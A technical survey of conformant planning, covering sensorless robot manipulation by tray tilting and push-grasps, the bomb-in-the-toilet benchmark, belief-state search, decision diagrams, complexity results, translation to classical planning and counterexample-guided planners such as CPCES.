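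The theory of reset words explains why this might work. In an idealised model that Mannam worked out by tilting a tray by hand, an L-shaped object has 40 resting states, and each tilt either moves it from its current state to exactly one other or leaves it where it is. The model is a finite automaton with eight inputs. If it has a reset word, any sequence that contains that word also resets it, and a random sequence is almost certain to contain the word eventually.

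To measure the uncertainty on the robot, the researchers divided the possible positions and angles into 27 cells and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the 500 trials in which the key was in cell $i$. Entropy is zero if all the trials agree, and about 4.75 bits if they are spread evenly over all the cells. It started at about 3.9 bits. The lowest value, which Mannam reports in the thesis version of the work, was 0.0376 bits after the 43rd tilt. That is the entropy of 498 trials in one cell and two in another.

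Most of the fall came in the first five tilts. After that, the key still occupied between two and six cells across the trials, and the number rose and fell. It could never rise in the idealised model, where every tilt has one certain outcome. Mannam also repeated Erdmann and Mason's five planned tilts 500 times on the robot, and they ended with an entropy comparable to the best value from the random sequence.

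These results are strong evidence that motion alone can remove most of the uncertainty, but they don't guarantee the outcome as a conformant plan would. The cells are also coarse, each covering about 67 mm by 67 mm of the tray and a third of a full turn, so two keys in the same cell may still lie quite differently. The arm's actions were guaranteed even though the outcome was not, since it made the same 50 tilts in every trial.

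The physical test used only one part, and the evidence for other shapes comes from simulation. The researchers first simulated 43 random sequences on a model of the Allen key. Of these, 29 brought all 10,000 simulated trials into one cell, the fastest in eight tilts. They then simulated the fastest sequence on 15 triangles. Ten ended in a single cell within 50 tilts, but the other five, which were symmetrical or much longer in one direction than the other, did not. The researchers concede that picking the best sequence for the key probably made the plan specific to that part.

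### Where correct plans go wrong

Friction is the main difficulty in the tray. Small variations in friction can turn the object as it slides across the floor, and friction can also determine whether it slides along a wall or sticks. A hard collision makes the object rebound, which magnifies small differences in its starting position. Mannam and colleagues deliberately used this effect when they shook the tray. They also simulated the fastest sequence for the key on floors where friction varied from place to place. The key ended in a single cell on 10 of 13 floors with little variation, but on none of the seven with medium or high variation.

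The real tray's metal also wore down during the experiment and its friction changed, so the researchers stopped after 500 trials, although a common rule for estimating such distributions required 2,460. A model that was accurate at the start may have been inaccurate by the end.

Goldberg assumes no friction between the part and the gripper's jaws. With friction, a part can wedge between the jaws on two of its corners instead of turning until an edge lies flat against a jaw. A linear bearing on one jaw nearly eliminates this problem. Goldberg also assumes that both jaws touch the part at the same moment. This is almost never exactly true, which is another reason to use push-grasps.

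Goldberg tested the push-grasp plans on robots at two universities, using the house-shaped part and a four-sided one. The plans worked as predicted in "almost all trials". Occasionally a part failed to settle against the jaw during a push. Goldberg suggests that the push may have been too short, or that the calculated centre of mass was wrong because the part was measured inaccurately or had uneven density. Either explanation would leave the proof sound, since the real part or push would have differed slightly from the one assumed in the proof.

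Manufacturing tolerances can have a larger effect. The margin of error in the rectangle's plan is $\arctan r - 45°$, where $r$ is the ratio of the long side to the short one. At $r = 1.5$ this is 11.3°, but for a part of 20.2 mm by 20.0 mm it is less than 0.3°. If each side of this part may be off by 0.2 mm, the side that should be longer will be the shorter one in some parts, and the two squeezes will leave those parts a quarter turn from the intended orientation. No other squeeze plan would fix this, because the gripper acts only on the outline, and a part of 20.0 mm by 20.2 mm has the same outline as the intended one turned by 90°.

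Goldberg listed planning for variations in shape and centre of mass as future work, and Akella and Mason later developed methods for parts of uncertain shape. In a factory, some failures are acceptable if something catches them. Goldberg proposed shorter plans that bring most parts into the most likely orientation, followed by a filter that rejects the rest, so the fixed plan doesn't have to work every time.

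### Touching surfaces on purpose

Most later motion planners avoid contact between the robot and its surroundings. Páll and Brock (2026), in *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints*, argue that this wastes an opportunity to reduce uncertainty, and they bring together several planners that seek out contact for that purpose. The simplest planner represents the robot's belief state as a set of simulated copies of the robot (20 in the experiments), each in a slightly different position, and builds a tree of possible motions.

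1. Pick a random target position, and choose a node of the tree to extend. The choice favours nodes that are close to the target and have little uncertainty.
2. Choose a motion. The robot can move freely, move until it touches something, or slide along a surface it is already touching.
3. Simulate the motion for every copy, with random errors, and add the result to the tree if it is valid.
4. Try to move from the new node to the goal, and stop if the copies end up close enough to it.

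When all the copies touch the same wall, their distance from it is known, as in Goldberg's square room. The method can plan for an arm with seven joints, for which computing every region from which a motion is certain to succeed would be impractical.

Páll and Brock call these plans conformant, but in a looser sense than the one used so far. The order of motions is fixed, but a touch sensor determines when some of them end. A plan also only has to reach the goal with high probability, rather than from every possible state. Simulating twenty copies can miss a rare failure. If the simulations are independent, a plan that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of succeeding in all twenty. The planner also assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings, so a wall in the wrong place would invalidate its predictions.

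A fixed sequence of motions works only when errors are moderate. With larger errors, the same motion may end with the left finger, the right finger, or both touching a surface. Páll and Brock's next planner divides the belief state by which fingers detect contact and finds a separate continuation for each case, producing a contingent plan.

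## Disarming a hidden bomb: search over sets of possible states

Most planning programs read a description made of facts and actions instead of a table of states, because every extra fact doubles the number of states. Researchers have long tested conformant planners of this kind on the "bomb in the toilet", a puzzle that McDermott described in 1987. One of several packages contains a bomb, and the agent can't tell which. Dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. But dunking any package clogs the toilet, and the agent must flush a clogged toilet before dunking a package in it.

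With ten packages and one toilet, the shortest conformant plan has 19 actions. The agent must dunk all ten packages, because a plan that skips one fails if the bomb is in that package. It can dunk a package only when the toilet is clear, so it must also flush between dunks, which adds nine flushes.

Extra toilets save flushes because a toilet must be flushed before every dunk except its first. With $p$ packages and $t$ toilets, a plan takes $p$ dunks and $p - t$ flushes, or $2p - t$ actions in all, provided there are at least as many packages as toilets. For ten packages and one to six toilets, Cimatti and Roveri's planner found plans of 19, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 14 actions. With ten toilets, ten dunks are enough.

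### Paths between belief states

Bonet and Geffner treat conformant planning as path-finding on a map where each point is a belief state. Each action leads from one belief state to exactly one other, even if the action's outcome is uncertain, so any path-finding method will work. The simplest is breadth-first search, which lists every belief state one action from the start, then those two actions away, and so on until it reaches one that contains only goal states.

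Cimatti and Roveri's running example has two packages. The toilet may be clogged at the start, and dunking a package may or may not clog it. The agent has to disarm the bomb and leave the toilet clear.

| After | What may be the case | States |
|---|---|---|
| the start | bomb armed in either package, toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | bomb armed in either package, toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk 1 | bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2, toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
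| Flush | bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2, toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk 2 | bomb disarmed in either package, toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | bomb disarmed in either package, toilet clear | 2 |

After Dunk 1, the toilet is clear in two of the four possible states and clogged in the other two, where the agent cannot dunk. An action's preconditions must hold in every possible state, so the agent has to flush before the next dunk. The plan must include every flush that might be necessary, so uncertainty about clogging does not make it shorter. With ten packages and a toilet that is clear at the start, it still has 19 actions.

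The number of possible belief states can be enormous. This example has three facts (which package holds the bomb, whether it is disarmed, and whether the toilet is clogged), which give eight states and 255 belief states. With $n$ true-or-false facts, there are $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n} - 1$ belief states. A search usually reaches only a small fraction of them. In the bomb problem with one toilet, the belief state depends only on which packages the agent has dunked and whether the toilet is clogged, so the number reached roughly doubles with each added package. Cimatti and Roveri's planner stored 2,046 belief states for ten packages and 131,070 for sixteen.

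### Searching backwards with decision diagrams

Cimatti and Roveri's planner works backward from the goal. Given a set of states $B$ and an action $a$, it computes the set of all states where $a$ can be taken and every outcome of $a$ lies in $B$. If a plan is guaranteed to work from $B$, then $a$ followed by that plan is guaranteed to work from the new set. The planner starts with the goal states and an empty plan, tries every action as the last step, then every action before those, and stops when one of its sets contains all the possible starting states.

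In the two-package example, one branch of this search runs as follows.

| Plan so far | States from which it is guaranteed to work |
|---|---|
| (empty) | bomb disarmed, toilet clear |
| Flush | bomb disarmed |
| Dunk 2, Flush | toilet clear, bomb disarmed or in package 2 |
| Flush, Dunk 2, Flush | bomb disarmed or in package 2 |
| Dunk 1, Flush, Dunk 2, Flush | toilet clear |
| Flush, Dunk 1, Flush, Dunk 2, Flush | all eight states |

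No plan can end with a dunk, because a dunk may leave the toilet clogged. The planner also drops any set it has already found. For example, flushing twice works from exactly the same states as flushing once. The number of sets is finite, so the search must end. If it runs out of new sets, no conformant plan exists. If it finds a plan, no shorter one exists, because the planner tries all shorter plans first.

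The planner stores these sets as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the facts, and following the answers for a given state shows whether that state belongs to the set. The questions always come in the same order, identical parts of the chart appear only once, and the chart omits any question whose answer makes no difference. The set "bomb disarmed" contains four states, but its diagram needs only one question. If the description included twenty more facts unrelated to the bomb, the set would contain about four million states and its diagram would still need only one question. The planner can also work out the previous step for every state and every action in one operation on the diagrams.

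As a result, the running time depends little on how many states are possible. With four packages and two toilets, Smith and Weld's planner, which builds a separate structure for every starting state, took 0.03 seconds when both toilets were known to be clear. When either toilet might be clogged, the number of starting states rose from 4 to 16 and the time rose to 146 seconds. Cimatti and Roveri's planner took at most 0.02 seconds in both cases on the same 300 MHz computer. It could also quickly prove that no plan exists. In one test, the agent has to collect good eggs in a bowl, but any egg may be bad, and a bad egg spoils the bowl. No plan is guaranteed to work if the agent can't sense bad eggs, and the planner proved this for twenty eggs in 0.44 seconds.

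Long plans are harder to find, because breadth-first search considers all the shorter ones first. With one toilet, the planner took 0.7 seconds for ten packages and 99 seconds for sixteen. Decision diagrams can also become very large. Their size depends on the order of the questions, and for some sets it is exponential in the number of facts whatever the order. Cimatti and Roveri acknowledge that it would be easy to construct a problem whose diagrams are too large for their planner, although this didn't happen with any of their test problems.

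### Storing the actions instead of the states

In 2004, Brafman and Hoffmann's *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* presented Conformant-FF, a planner that stores a description of the possible starting states and the sequence of actions so far, rather than the belief states themselves. Together these determine the current belief state, and the planner computes the facts it needs about that belief state from them.

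What it needs is the list of known facts, meaning those that are true in every state in the belief state. An action is applicable if all its preconditions are known, and a plan is complete if all the facts in the goal are known. To test a fact, the planner writes a logical formula with a separate copy of every fact for each moment in the plan. The formula states what may be true at the start, what each action changes, and that everything else stays as it was. The planner then adds the claim that the fact is false at the end and runs a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a whole formula true. If $\varphi(P)$ is the formula for the action sequence $P$, which has $n$ actions, and $p_n$ stands for the fact at the end, then the fact is known exactly when

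$$\varphi(P) \wedge \neg p_n$$

has no solution.

In an example with two packages and a clear toilet, the plan is Dunk 1, Flush, Dunk 2. If the bomb were still armed at the end, it could not have been in either package, because dunking that package would have disarmed it. But the starting description places it in one of the two, so the formula has no solution and "disarmed" is a known fact. For the shorter plan Dunk 1, the solver finds a solution in which the bomb is in package 2. Each solution is a counterexample, a possible starting state from which the plan leaves the fact false.

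This reasoning is necessary only when actions have conditional effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Brafman and Hoffmann point out that any planner that searches forwards from the start can easily handle conformant problems without conditional effects. Each action then does the same thing in every state, so the planner can update a list of known facts.

Conformant-FF uses little memory, but each test covers the whole sequence of actions, so long plans take more time. Brafman and Hoffmann compared it with MBP, a planner by Bertoli and Cimatti that uses decision diagrams, allowing 25 minutes per problem on a 2.4 GHz computer. With as many toilets as packages, Conformant-FF solved the problem for 100 packages in 2.4 seconds, while MBP took 51 seconds for 20 packages and failed for 50. With 100 packages and only one toilet, where the shortest plan has 199 actions, MBP took 11 seconds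 and Conformant-FF took 114.

Conformant-FF did best on problems that resemble ordinary planning with some uncertainty added. One delivery problem has ten cities and ten parcels, each of which may be at any of four places in its city. Conformant-FF found a plan with 120 actions in 71 seconds, and MBP found none. Conformant-FF did worst on a problem where a robot starts in an unknown room in a ring of rooms and must close and then lock every window. It took 51 seconds for four rooms and failed for five, while MBP solved six in 0.07 seconds. Conformant-FF spent much of its time checking whether the search had already reached an equally good belief state. Without this check, it solved the four-room problem in 4.8 seconds and the six-room problem in 446 seconds.

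### Why the distance to the goal is hard to estimate

A planner that tries action sequences blindly soon has too many to consider, so most planners estimate how far each belief state is from the goal and explore the closest first. Good estimates exist for a single state. Conformant-FF, for example, solves a much easier problem in which no action makes a true fact false, then counts the actions in that plan. For a belief state, the planner has to combine the estimates for all its members, and their separate distances may be a poor guide to the distance for all of them together.

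In the bomb problem with ten packages, every possible starting state is one action from the goal, since dunking the package that holds the bomb disarms it. The belief state that contains all ten is 19 actions from the goal. Bonet and Geffner's planner estimates a belief state's distance from the goal as that of its farthest member, which here is 1. In their tests, this estimate did not change how long the bomb problems took to solve.

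This estimate works well when the same actions help in every state. In another of Bonet and Geffner's tests, a robot at an unknown position on a 20-by-20 grid has to reach a given corner, and moving into a wall does nothing. The farthest position is 38 moves away, and the same 38 moves bring the robot to the corner from any other position, so the estimate is exact at the start. Using it cut the planning time from 54 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

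Adding the distances instead gives 10 for the bomb problem, which is closer to 19, but 7,600 for the grid. *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* (Bryce, Kambhampati and Smith, 2011) compares several such rules on a small example. Belief state A has two members, 5 and 3 actions from the goal, and belief state B has one member, 8 actions away.

| Estimate | A | B | Explored first |
|---|---|---|---|
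| largest distance | 5 | 8 | A |
| sum of distances | 8 | 8 | either |
| separate plans merged, counting shared actions once | 7 | 8 | A |
| number of states | 2 | 1 | B |

Merging the plans takes more work, but Bryce and colleagues found it more accurate on many conformant problems. MBP and several related planners count the states in each set. This makes sense when the main task is to remove uncertainty, as in the ring of rooms, but it ignores how far the remaining states are from the goal. In the two-package plan above, the count goes 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, so it is as low after the first flush as at the end.

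None of these rules accounts for actions that help in one state and harm in another. In the earlier example of the machine with a trap, the largest distance is 1 and the sum is 3, although no plan works from all three starting states. Bryce and colleagues use such conflicts to discard belief states from which they can prove the goal unreachable, but not to correct the estimates.

### How hard it is to find a plan

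In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999), Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete for problems described by facts and actions. EXPSPACE is defined like PSPACE, but allows memory exponential in the length of the description. Deciding whether an ordinary plan exists, given the same kind of description, is only PSPACE-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXPSPACE-complete problem, and unlike most results of this sort, this one has been proved without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

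The search that stores only the current belief state and a step count works here as it did for finite machines, but it now needs exponential memory because a belief state lists which of the $2^n$ states are possible. The search can stop counting at $2^{2^n}$, since a plan that returns to an earlier belief state could leave out the steps in between. For ten facts, this limit has 309 digits.

Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* shows that nothing less is enough by turning any computation that uses exponential memory into a planning problem. The computation runs on a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape has too many cells for a short description to include a fact about each one, so the planning problem tracks only one "watched" cell, and the agent doesn't know which cell it is. Each action stands for a step in which the machine reads a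 particular symbol. If the machine is at the watched cell, the action is legal only if the cell contains that symbol. A plan with a wrong symbol for any cell therefore contains an action that is illegal in the possible starting state where that cell is watched. As a result, the only conformant plans are those that carry out the computation correctly to the end. Every action has a predictable outcome, so uncertainty about the starting state is enough to make planning this hard.

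The problem is easier when actions are deterministic and have no conditional effects. Haslum and Jonsson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary planning, even if the agent knows little about the starting state.

Another restriction is to limit the plan's length to some fixed polynomial in the size of the description. Deciding whether such a plan exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level involve deciding whether there is some $x$ that passes an easy test for every $y$. Here $x$ is a plan, $y$ is a starting state together with the outcomes of any uncertain actions, and the test is to run the plan and see whether it reaches the goal. Ordinary planning has only one starting state, so the "every $y$" condition is unnecessary and finding a short plan is NP-complete.

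These results concern the worst case, and the planners above solved many large problems in seconds. But the results apply to every system that contains a general conformant planner, and Azran and colleagues acknowledge that their household robot has the same exponential worst case.

### Approving a plan

Checking a finished plan still requires considering every $y$. Brafman and Hoffmann proved that deciding whether a given fact is certain to hold after a given sequence of actions is co-NP-complete. Their proof uses a single action and any logic puzzle of the kind used in the proof about reset words. The starting states are all the ways of making the puzzle's variables true or false, and the action turns on an alarm if at least one clause is not satisfied. The alarm is certain to be on afterwards exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so even a one-step plan can be as hard to check as the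 hardest of these puzzles.

To reject a plan, a reviewer needs only one starting state from which it fails, along with the outcomes of any uncertain actions. Anyone can then confirm the failure by running the plan from that state with those outcomes. To approve the plan, the reviewer must rule out every such state. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some correct plans have no short proof that they are correct, so even an honest planner can't always give the reviewer one.

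Random testing is a poor substitute for proving that a plan works from every starting state. Twenty unknown true-or-false facts allow about a million starting states. If a plan fails from only one of them, 10,000 random tests will miss it about 99% of the time. A satisfiability solver is a better check because it either finds a failing state or proves that there is none. Many solvers can also write out the proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The proof may be very long in the worst case, but in Brafman and Hoffmann's experiments each solver check took little computation, even with a very basic solver.

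How hard a plan is to check depends on how the unknown facts interact. If each of 100 packages may or may not contain a bomb, there are about $10^{30}$ starting states, but a reviewer can still check a plan by hand, because whether a bomb is disarmed depends only on whether its own package went into a toilet. The reviewer checks that the plan dunks every package and flushes each used toilet before dunking another package in it. Checking is hard when an effect depends on many unknown facts at once, as the alarm does.

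Checking only that the agent will take no action outside a permitted list is much easier, because a reviewer can do it by reading the plan once, however many starting states there are.

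## Moving an object from an unknown location: reduction to ordinary planning

A planner that searches through belief states has to store large sets of states and estimate how far each set is from the goal. Palacios and Geffner avoid both tasks by rewriting a conformant problem as an ordinary planning problem with one known starting state. Any existing planner can then solve the rewritten problem.

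Their main example is a robot hand and an object. The hand is empty, the object is at $l_1$ or $l_2$, and it must end up at $l_3$. Neither of the robot's two kinds of action has a precondition:

- **pick($l$)** picks up the object if the hand is empty and the object is at $l$. If the hand already holds the object, the action puts it down at $l$. Otherwise it does nothing.
- **drop($l$)** puts the object down at $l$ if the hand holds it, and otherwise does nothing.

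One conformant plan tries both places in turn, with pick($l_1$) and drop($l_3$) first, then pick($l_2$) and another drop($l_3$). If the object starts at $l_1$, the first two actions move it to $l_3$ and the last two do nothing. If it starts at $l_2$, the first two do nothing and the last two move it to $l_3$.

The robot needs the first drop because it cannot tell whether it holds anything, and its hand must be empty before it tries the second place. Without that drop, the plan would be pick($l_1$), pick($l_2$), drop($l_3$), which works only if the object starts at $l_2$. If the object starts at $l_1$, the hand is already full at the second pick, so that action puts the object down at $l_2$, and the final drop does nothing.

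### Keeping track of what each assumption implies

The translation replaces facts about the world with facts about what is known. For every fact $L$, it adds a fact $KL/t$, which means that if $t$ was true at the start, $L$ is true now. Palacios and Geffner call the assumption $t$ a tag. Here the tags are "the object started at $l_1$" and "the object started at $l_2$". A fact $KL$ without a tag means that $L$ is true wherever the object started.

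The object's location is unknown, but every $K$ fact has a definite value. At the start, for example, "known to be at $l_1$, if it started at $l_1$" is true and "known to be at $l_1$" is false. An ordinary planner can therefore treat $K$ facts like any other facts.

The actions change too. Each conditional effect $C \to L$ becomes a pair of rules for every tag:

$$KC/t \to KL/t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg K\neg C/t \to \neg K\neg L/t.$$

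The first is a support rule. If $C$ is known under the assumption $t$, then $L$ becomes known under $t$. The second is a cancellation rule. If $C$ could be true under $t$, the action may have made $L$ true, so the planner can no longer count "not $L$" as known under $t$.

Finally, the translation adds merge actions. A merge makes $L$ known without any tag if $L$ is known under each tag in a list and at least one of those tags must have been true at the start. Merges are steps of reasoning by cases, and the robot skips them when it carries out the plan.

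| After | Known if the object started at $l_1$ | Known if it started at $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| the start | at $l_1$ | at $l_2$ |
| pick($l_1$) | in the hand | at $l_2$ |
| drop($l_3$) | at $l_3$ | at $l_2$ |
| pick($l_2$) | at $l_3$ | in the hand |
| drop($l_3$) | at $l_3$ | at $l_3$ |
| merge | at $l_3$, whatever the start | at $l_3$, whatever the start |

The cancellation rules exclude the faulty plan. After pick($l_1$), the object is known to be in the hand if it started at $l_1$. The action pick($l_2$) then cancels that entry, because it empties a full hand. Without the cancellation, "in the hand" would remain recorded under both tags, a merge would succeed, and the planner would accept a plan that leaves the object at $l_2$ if it started at $l_1$.

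A simpler version of the translation has no tags and records only what is known unconditionally. It is fast, but it finds no plan here, because without tags the object is never known to be in the hand.

A translation is sound if every plan for the translated problem becomes a conformant plan once the merges are removed. Palacios and Geffner prove that the translation is sound for any choice of tags and merges, as long as each tag is possible and at least one tag in each merge must be true. A translation is complete if every conformant plan corresponds to a plan for the translated problem. If a complete translation has no solution, then no conformant plan exists. Using one tag for each possible starting state always gives a complete translation, which Palacios and Geffner call exhaustive.

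The translation also improves the planner's estimates of distance to the goal. In the bomb problem with ten packages, the farthest starting state is only one action from the goal, but the shortest plan that works from every starting state has 19 actions. After translation, the planner has to establish "disarmed" under ten tags, one for each package, and each tag requires its own dunk, so even an estimate that ignores clogging includes ten dunks.

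### Conformant width

The exhaustive translation is impractical when there are many starting states. Suppose ten parcels are each at one of ten places, and the goal is to deliver them all. There are $10^{10}$ starting states, and the exhaustive translation has one tag for each. But whether a parcel arrives depends only on where that parcel started, so ten tags per parcel are enough, or 100 in all.

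Conformant width measures the extent to which a problem can be separated in this way. For each fact $L$ in the goal or in a precondition, the planner computes its width as follows.

1. Collect the uncertain starting information that is relevant to $L$. A fact is relevant if a chain of conditional effects leads from it to $L$. Preconditions don't create such links, because they must be known to hold before the agent acts.
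2. Write this information as a list of clauses, such as "the object is at $l_1$ or $l_2$". A fact that may simply be true or false gives the clause "$p$ or not $p$".
3. Find the smallest set of clauses such that choosing one alternative from each settles all the others. The number of clauses in this set is the width of $L$.

The width of the problem is the largest width of any of these facts. The pick-and-drop example has width 1, because nothing else is unknown once the object's starting location is fixed. If two unrelated unknown facts both affect the same goal, the width is 2, and the translation needs a tag for each of the four combinations of their truth values.

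Each tag combines one alternative from each clause in the set. If the width is $i$ and no clause has more than $m$ alternatives, each fact needs at most $m^i$ tags. The planner also has to find the right set of clauses, and $c$ clauses form at most about $c^i$ sets of size $i$. For a fixed $i$, both numbers are polynomial in the size of the problem. Palacios and Geffner prove that the resulting translation is complete for every problem of width at most $i$, provided that the starting description is in a standard form that makes its consequences easy to read off.

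Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete in general, but a problem of bounded width can be translated into an ordinary planning problem of similar size, and ordinary planning is only PSPACE-complete. Ten of the fifteen families of test problems that Palacios and Geffner list have width 1, including the bomb problem and the ring of rooms with windows to lock.

A small change to a problem can raise its width sharply. Suppose the robot can pick up a parcel only when its hand is empty. Whether it picks up the second parcel may then depend on whether it is already holding the first, and therefore on where the first one started. The starting places of all the parcels become relevant to one another, and the width equals the number of parcels. In extreme cases, such as sorting a list of unknown values, the width equals the number of unknown facts and the translation can be as large as the exhaustive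 one.

Width measures how many tags are needed to capture every conformant plan. A translation with fewer tags is sometimes enough to find one plan, so Palacios and Geffner's planner, T0, first tries the translation for width 1 and uses a complete one only if that fails.

### Critical starting states

A few tags can replace an exponential number of starting states because a plan that works from the harder states also works from the rest.

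Suppose a dark room has 20 lamps, and at least one works, but nobody knows which. The working lamps could be any nonempty subset of the 20, so there are 1,048,575 starting states. A plan that gives light in each of the 20 states with exactly one working lamp must switch on every lamp, so it also gives light when more of them work. These 20 states form what Palacios and Geffner call a basis, a set of starting states such that any plan that works from all of them works from every starting state. They prove that every problem of bounded width has a basis of polynomial size. To build it, they choose a starting state for each tag in which the tag is true and as few other true facts as possible could help the plan.

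The argument requires that the extra facts do no harm. If two lit lamps blew a fuse, switching on all 20 would still work from each of the 20 critical states but would fail from most of the others. The definition of relevance accounts for this, because adding the fuse to the model makes it relevant that a lamp does *not* work, and the 20 states then no longer form a basis.

A basis can be even smaller than the tags suggest. In *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*, Grastien and Scala (2018) consider an agent that starts anywhere on an empty five-by-five grid and must reach the centre, where moving into a wall has no effect. Two opposite corners form a basis. Moves never reverse the left-to-right or bottom-to-top order of two possible positions, so a plan that reaches the centre from both corners also reaches it from every position between them.

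This also makes a plan easier to approve. A reviewer who has a proven basis of 20 states can verify the plan with 20 runs, even if the problem has a million starting states.

### How the translation compared with other planners

Palacios and Geffner gave the exhaustive translation to FF, an ordinary planner, and compared the result with two planners that search through belief states, Conformant-FF (an extension of FF) and POND (by Bryce and colleagues). In the grid problems, the agent starts in one of the four corners and must reach the centre. In the bomb problems, any of the packages may contain a bomb. Each planner had two hours and 2.1 gigabytes of memory.

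| Problem | Starting states | Exhaustive translation | POND | Conformant-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-by-16 grid | 4 | 0.2 s | 1,131 s | 13.1 s |
| 24-by-24 grid | 4 | 0.7 s | over 2 hours | 321 s |
| 116-by-116 grid | 4 | 581 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 10 packages, one toilet | about 1,000 | 5.9 s | 1 s | under 0.1 s |
| 20 packages, one toilet | about 1 million | out of memory | 4,139 s | under 0.1 s |

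The grids show that a problem can be hard even with only four starting states, because the agent has to remove its uncertainty about its position before heading for the centre. The exhaustive translation works well on the grids, but with 20 packages it needs about a million tags and runs out of memory.

T0 needs only one tag per package, and it solved the 20-package problem in 0.1 seconds. It also solved a 120-by-120 corner-start grid, which was too large for the exhaustive translation, and a ring of 30 rooms, whereas Conformant-FF had failed with eight. Part of the gain comes from faster search steps. On a problem about opening a safe with 100 possible combinations, Conformant-FF and FF both examined about 100 points, but Conformant-FF took 1,747 seconds and FF took almost no time on the translated problem. The estimates were often better too. On a 12-by-12 grid with a completely unknown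 start, FF found a plan after examining 72 points, while Conformant-FF examined 39,000 without finding one.

But T0's plans could be very long. On an 80-by-80 grid with the agent starting in a corner, T0 found a plan of 1,798 actions in 38 seconds. MBP, which uses decision diagrams, took 650 seconds but found a plan of only 240 actions. When the agent could start anywhere on the grid, T0 ran out of memory at 100 by 100, while KACMBP, a planner related to MBP, solved a 120-by-120 grid in 0.4 seconds.

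T0 won the conformant track of the International Planning Competition in 2006. In 2008 it lost to CPA(H), a planner that searches through belief states. A bug had caused T0 to treat some problems of width 1 as wider, and it solved only 20 of the 90 problems in one family. With the bug fixed, it solved 60, still fewer than CPA(H)'s 76.

### Repairing a plan for one starting state

Later planners avoid the computation that many starting states require by working on a few at a time. *On Computing Conformant Plans Using Classical Planners* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2012) presented GC[LAMA], which finds an ordinary plan for one starting state and then inserts actions to make it work for the others. In the pick-and-drop example, it could begin with pick($l_1$), drop($l_3$), which works if the object starts at $l_1$. If the object starts at $l_2$, this plan leaves it there. Adding pick($l_2$),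 drop($l_3$) at the end gives the conformant plan above.

A repair for one starting state can spoil the plan for another. Suppose the repair must also make the original first pick, pick($l_1$), succeed when the object starts at $l_2$. The agent must then move the object to $l_1$ first, which it can do with pick($l_2$), pick($l_1$), because the second pick puts the object down. The repaired plan is pick($l_2$), pick($l_1$), pick($l_1$), drop($l_3$). But if the object starts at $l_1$, the second action picks it up and the third puts it down again, so it never leaves $l_1$.

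GC[LAMA] therefore checks the finished plan and starts again from a different ordinary plan if the check fails, so any plan it returns is conformant. But it can fail to find a conformant plan that exists, because the ordinary planner may not produce every possible starting plan, and some that it does produce cannot be repaired.

### Planning for a sample of starting states

*CPCES* (Grastien and Scala, 2020) uses counterexamples to choose which starting states to plan for. Its planner keeps a sample of starting states, initially empty, and repeats three steps.

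1. Find a plan that works from every state in the sample. If there is none, the whole problem has no conformant plan, and the search ends.
2. Use a satisfiability solver to look for a starting state from which the plan fails. If there is none, the plan is conformant, and the search ends.
3. Add that state to the sample and return to the first step.

Grastien and Scala trace an earlier version of the planner on the five-by-five grid. The squares run from (0, 0) in the bottom left corner to (4, 4) in the top right, and the goal is (2, 2).

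| Sample | Plan | Starting state from which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| none | do nothing | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | east 2, north 2 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0), (1, 0) | west 1, east 2, north 2 | (4, 4) |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 4) | east 4, west 2, north 4, south 2 | none |

The planner considers only three of the 25 starting positions to construct its plans, but the last plan works from all of them, because the solver has proved that no counterexample exists. The method is sound and complete for problems where every action has exactly one possible outcome. If the planner keeps all its counterexamples, each new one must contain a tag that no earlier one contained, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of tags. The grid has ten tags, five for the columns and five for the rows, so the search takes at most eleven rounds.

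The method can also show why no plan exists. In one test, the grid contains a swamp that the agent can enter but not leave. Whether the agent gets stuck depends on its row and column together, so the width rises from 1 to 2. If the grid has no interior walls and the swamp is away from the edge, no plan is guaranteed to reach the centre. On a 20-by-20 grid, Grastien and Scala's original version took 733 seconds to prove this and collected 138 starting states. A version that discards redundant counterexamples took 14 seconds and ended with ten starting states. No single plan works from all ten, which is why no guaranteed plan exists.

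Discarding counterexamples slows the planner down when it needs them again later. With a wall next to the swamp, a plan does exist. On an 18-by-18 grid of this kind, the version that kept every counterexample found a plan in 115 rounds and 210 seconds, while the version that discarded redundant ones took 2,791 rounds and 2,382 seconds. In other problems every starting state matters, so using a sample cannot save much work. If an object may be in any of $n$ places, the shortest guaranteed plan has to try all of them. A planner that always looks for the shortest plan will keep leaving out a place until the sample contains all $n$ states.

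Other work has made the method faster and more general. *Improvements to CPCES* (Zhang and Grastien, 2023) reduces the number of rounds by starting with several carefully chosen counterexamples. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes.

Fang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, combine counterexamples with plan repair. When the solver finds a starting state from which the plan fails, their planner, iGC, keeps the plan and inserts actions only for that state. It also removes any stretch of the plan that has no net effect on the sampled states. Fang and colleagues gave nine planners an hour for each of 1,179 problems. iGC solved 989, followed by DNF, which searches through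 belief states, with 784, and GC[LAMA] with 761. Two versions of CPCES solved 481 and 473, partly because they could not read some of the problem files.

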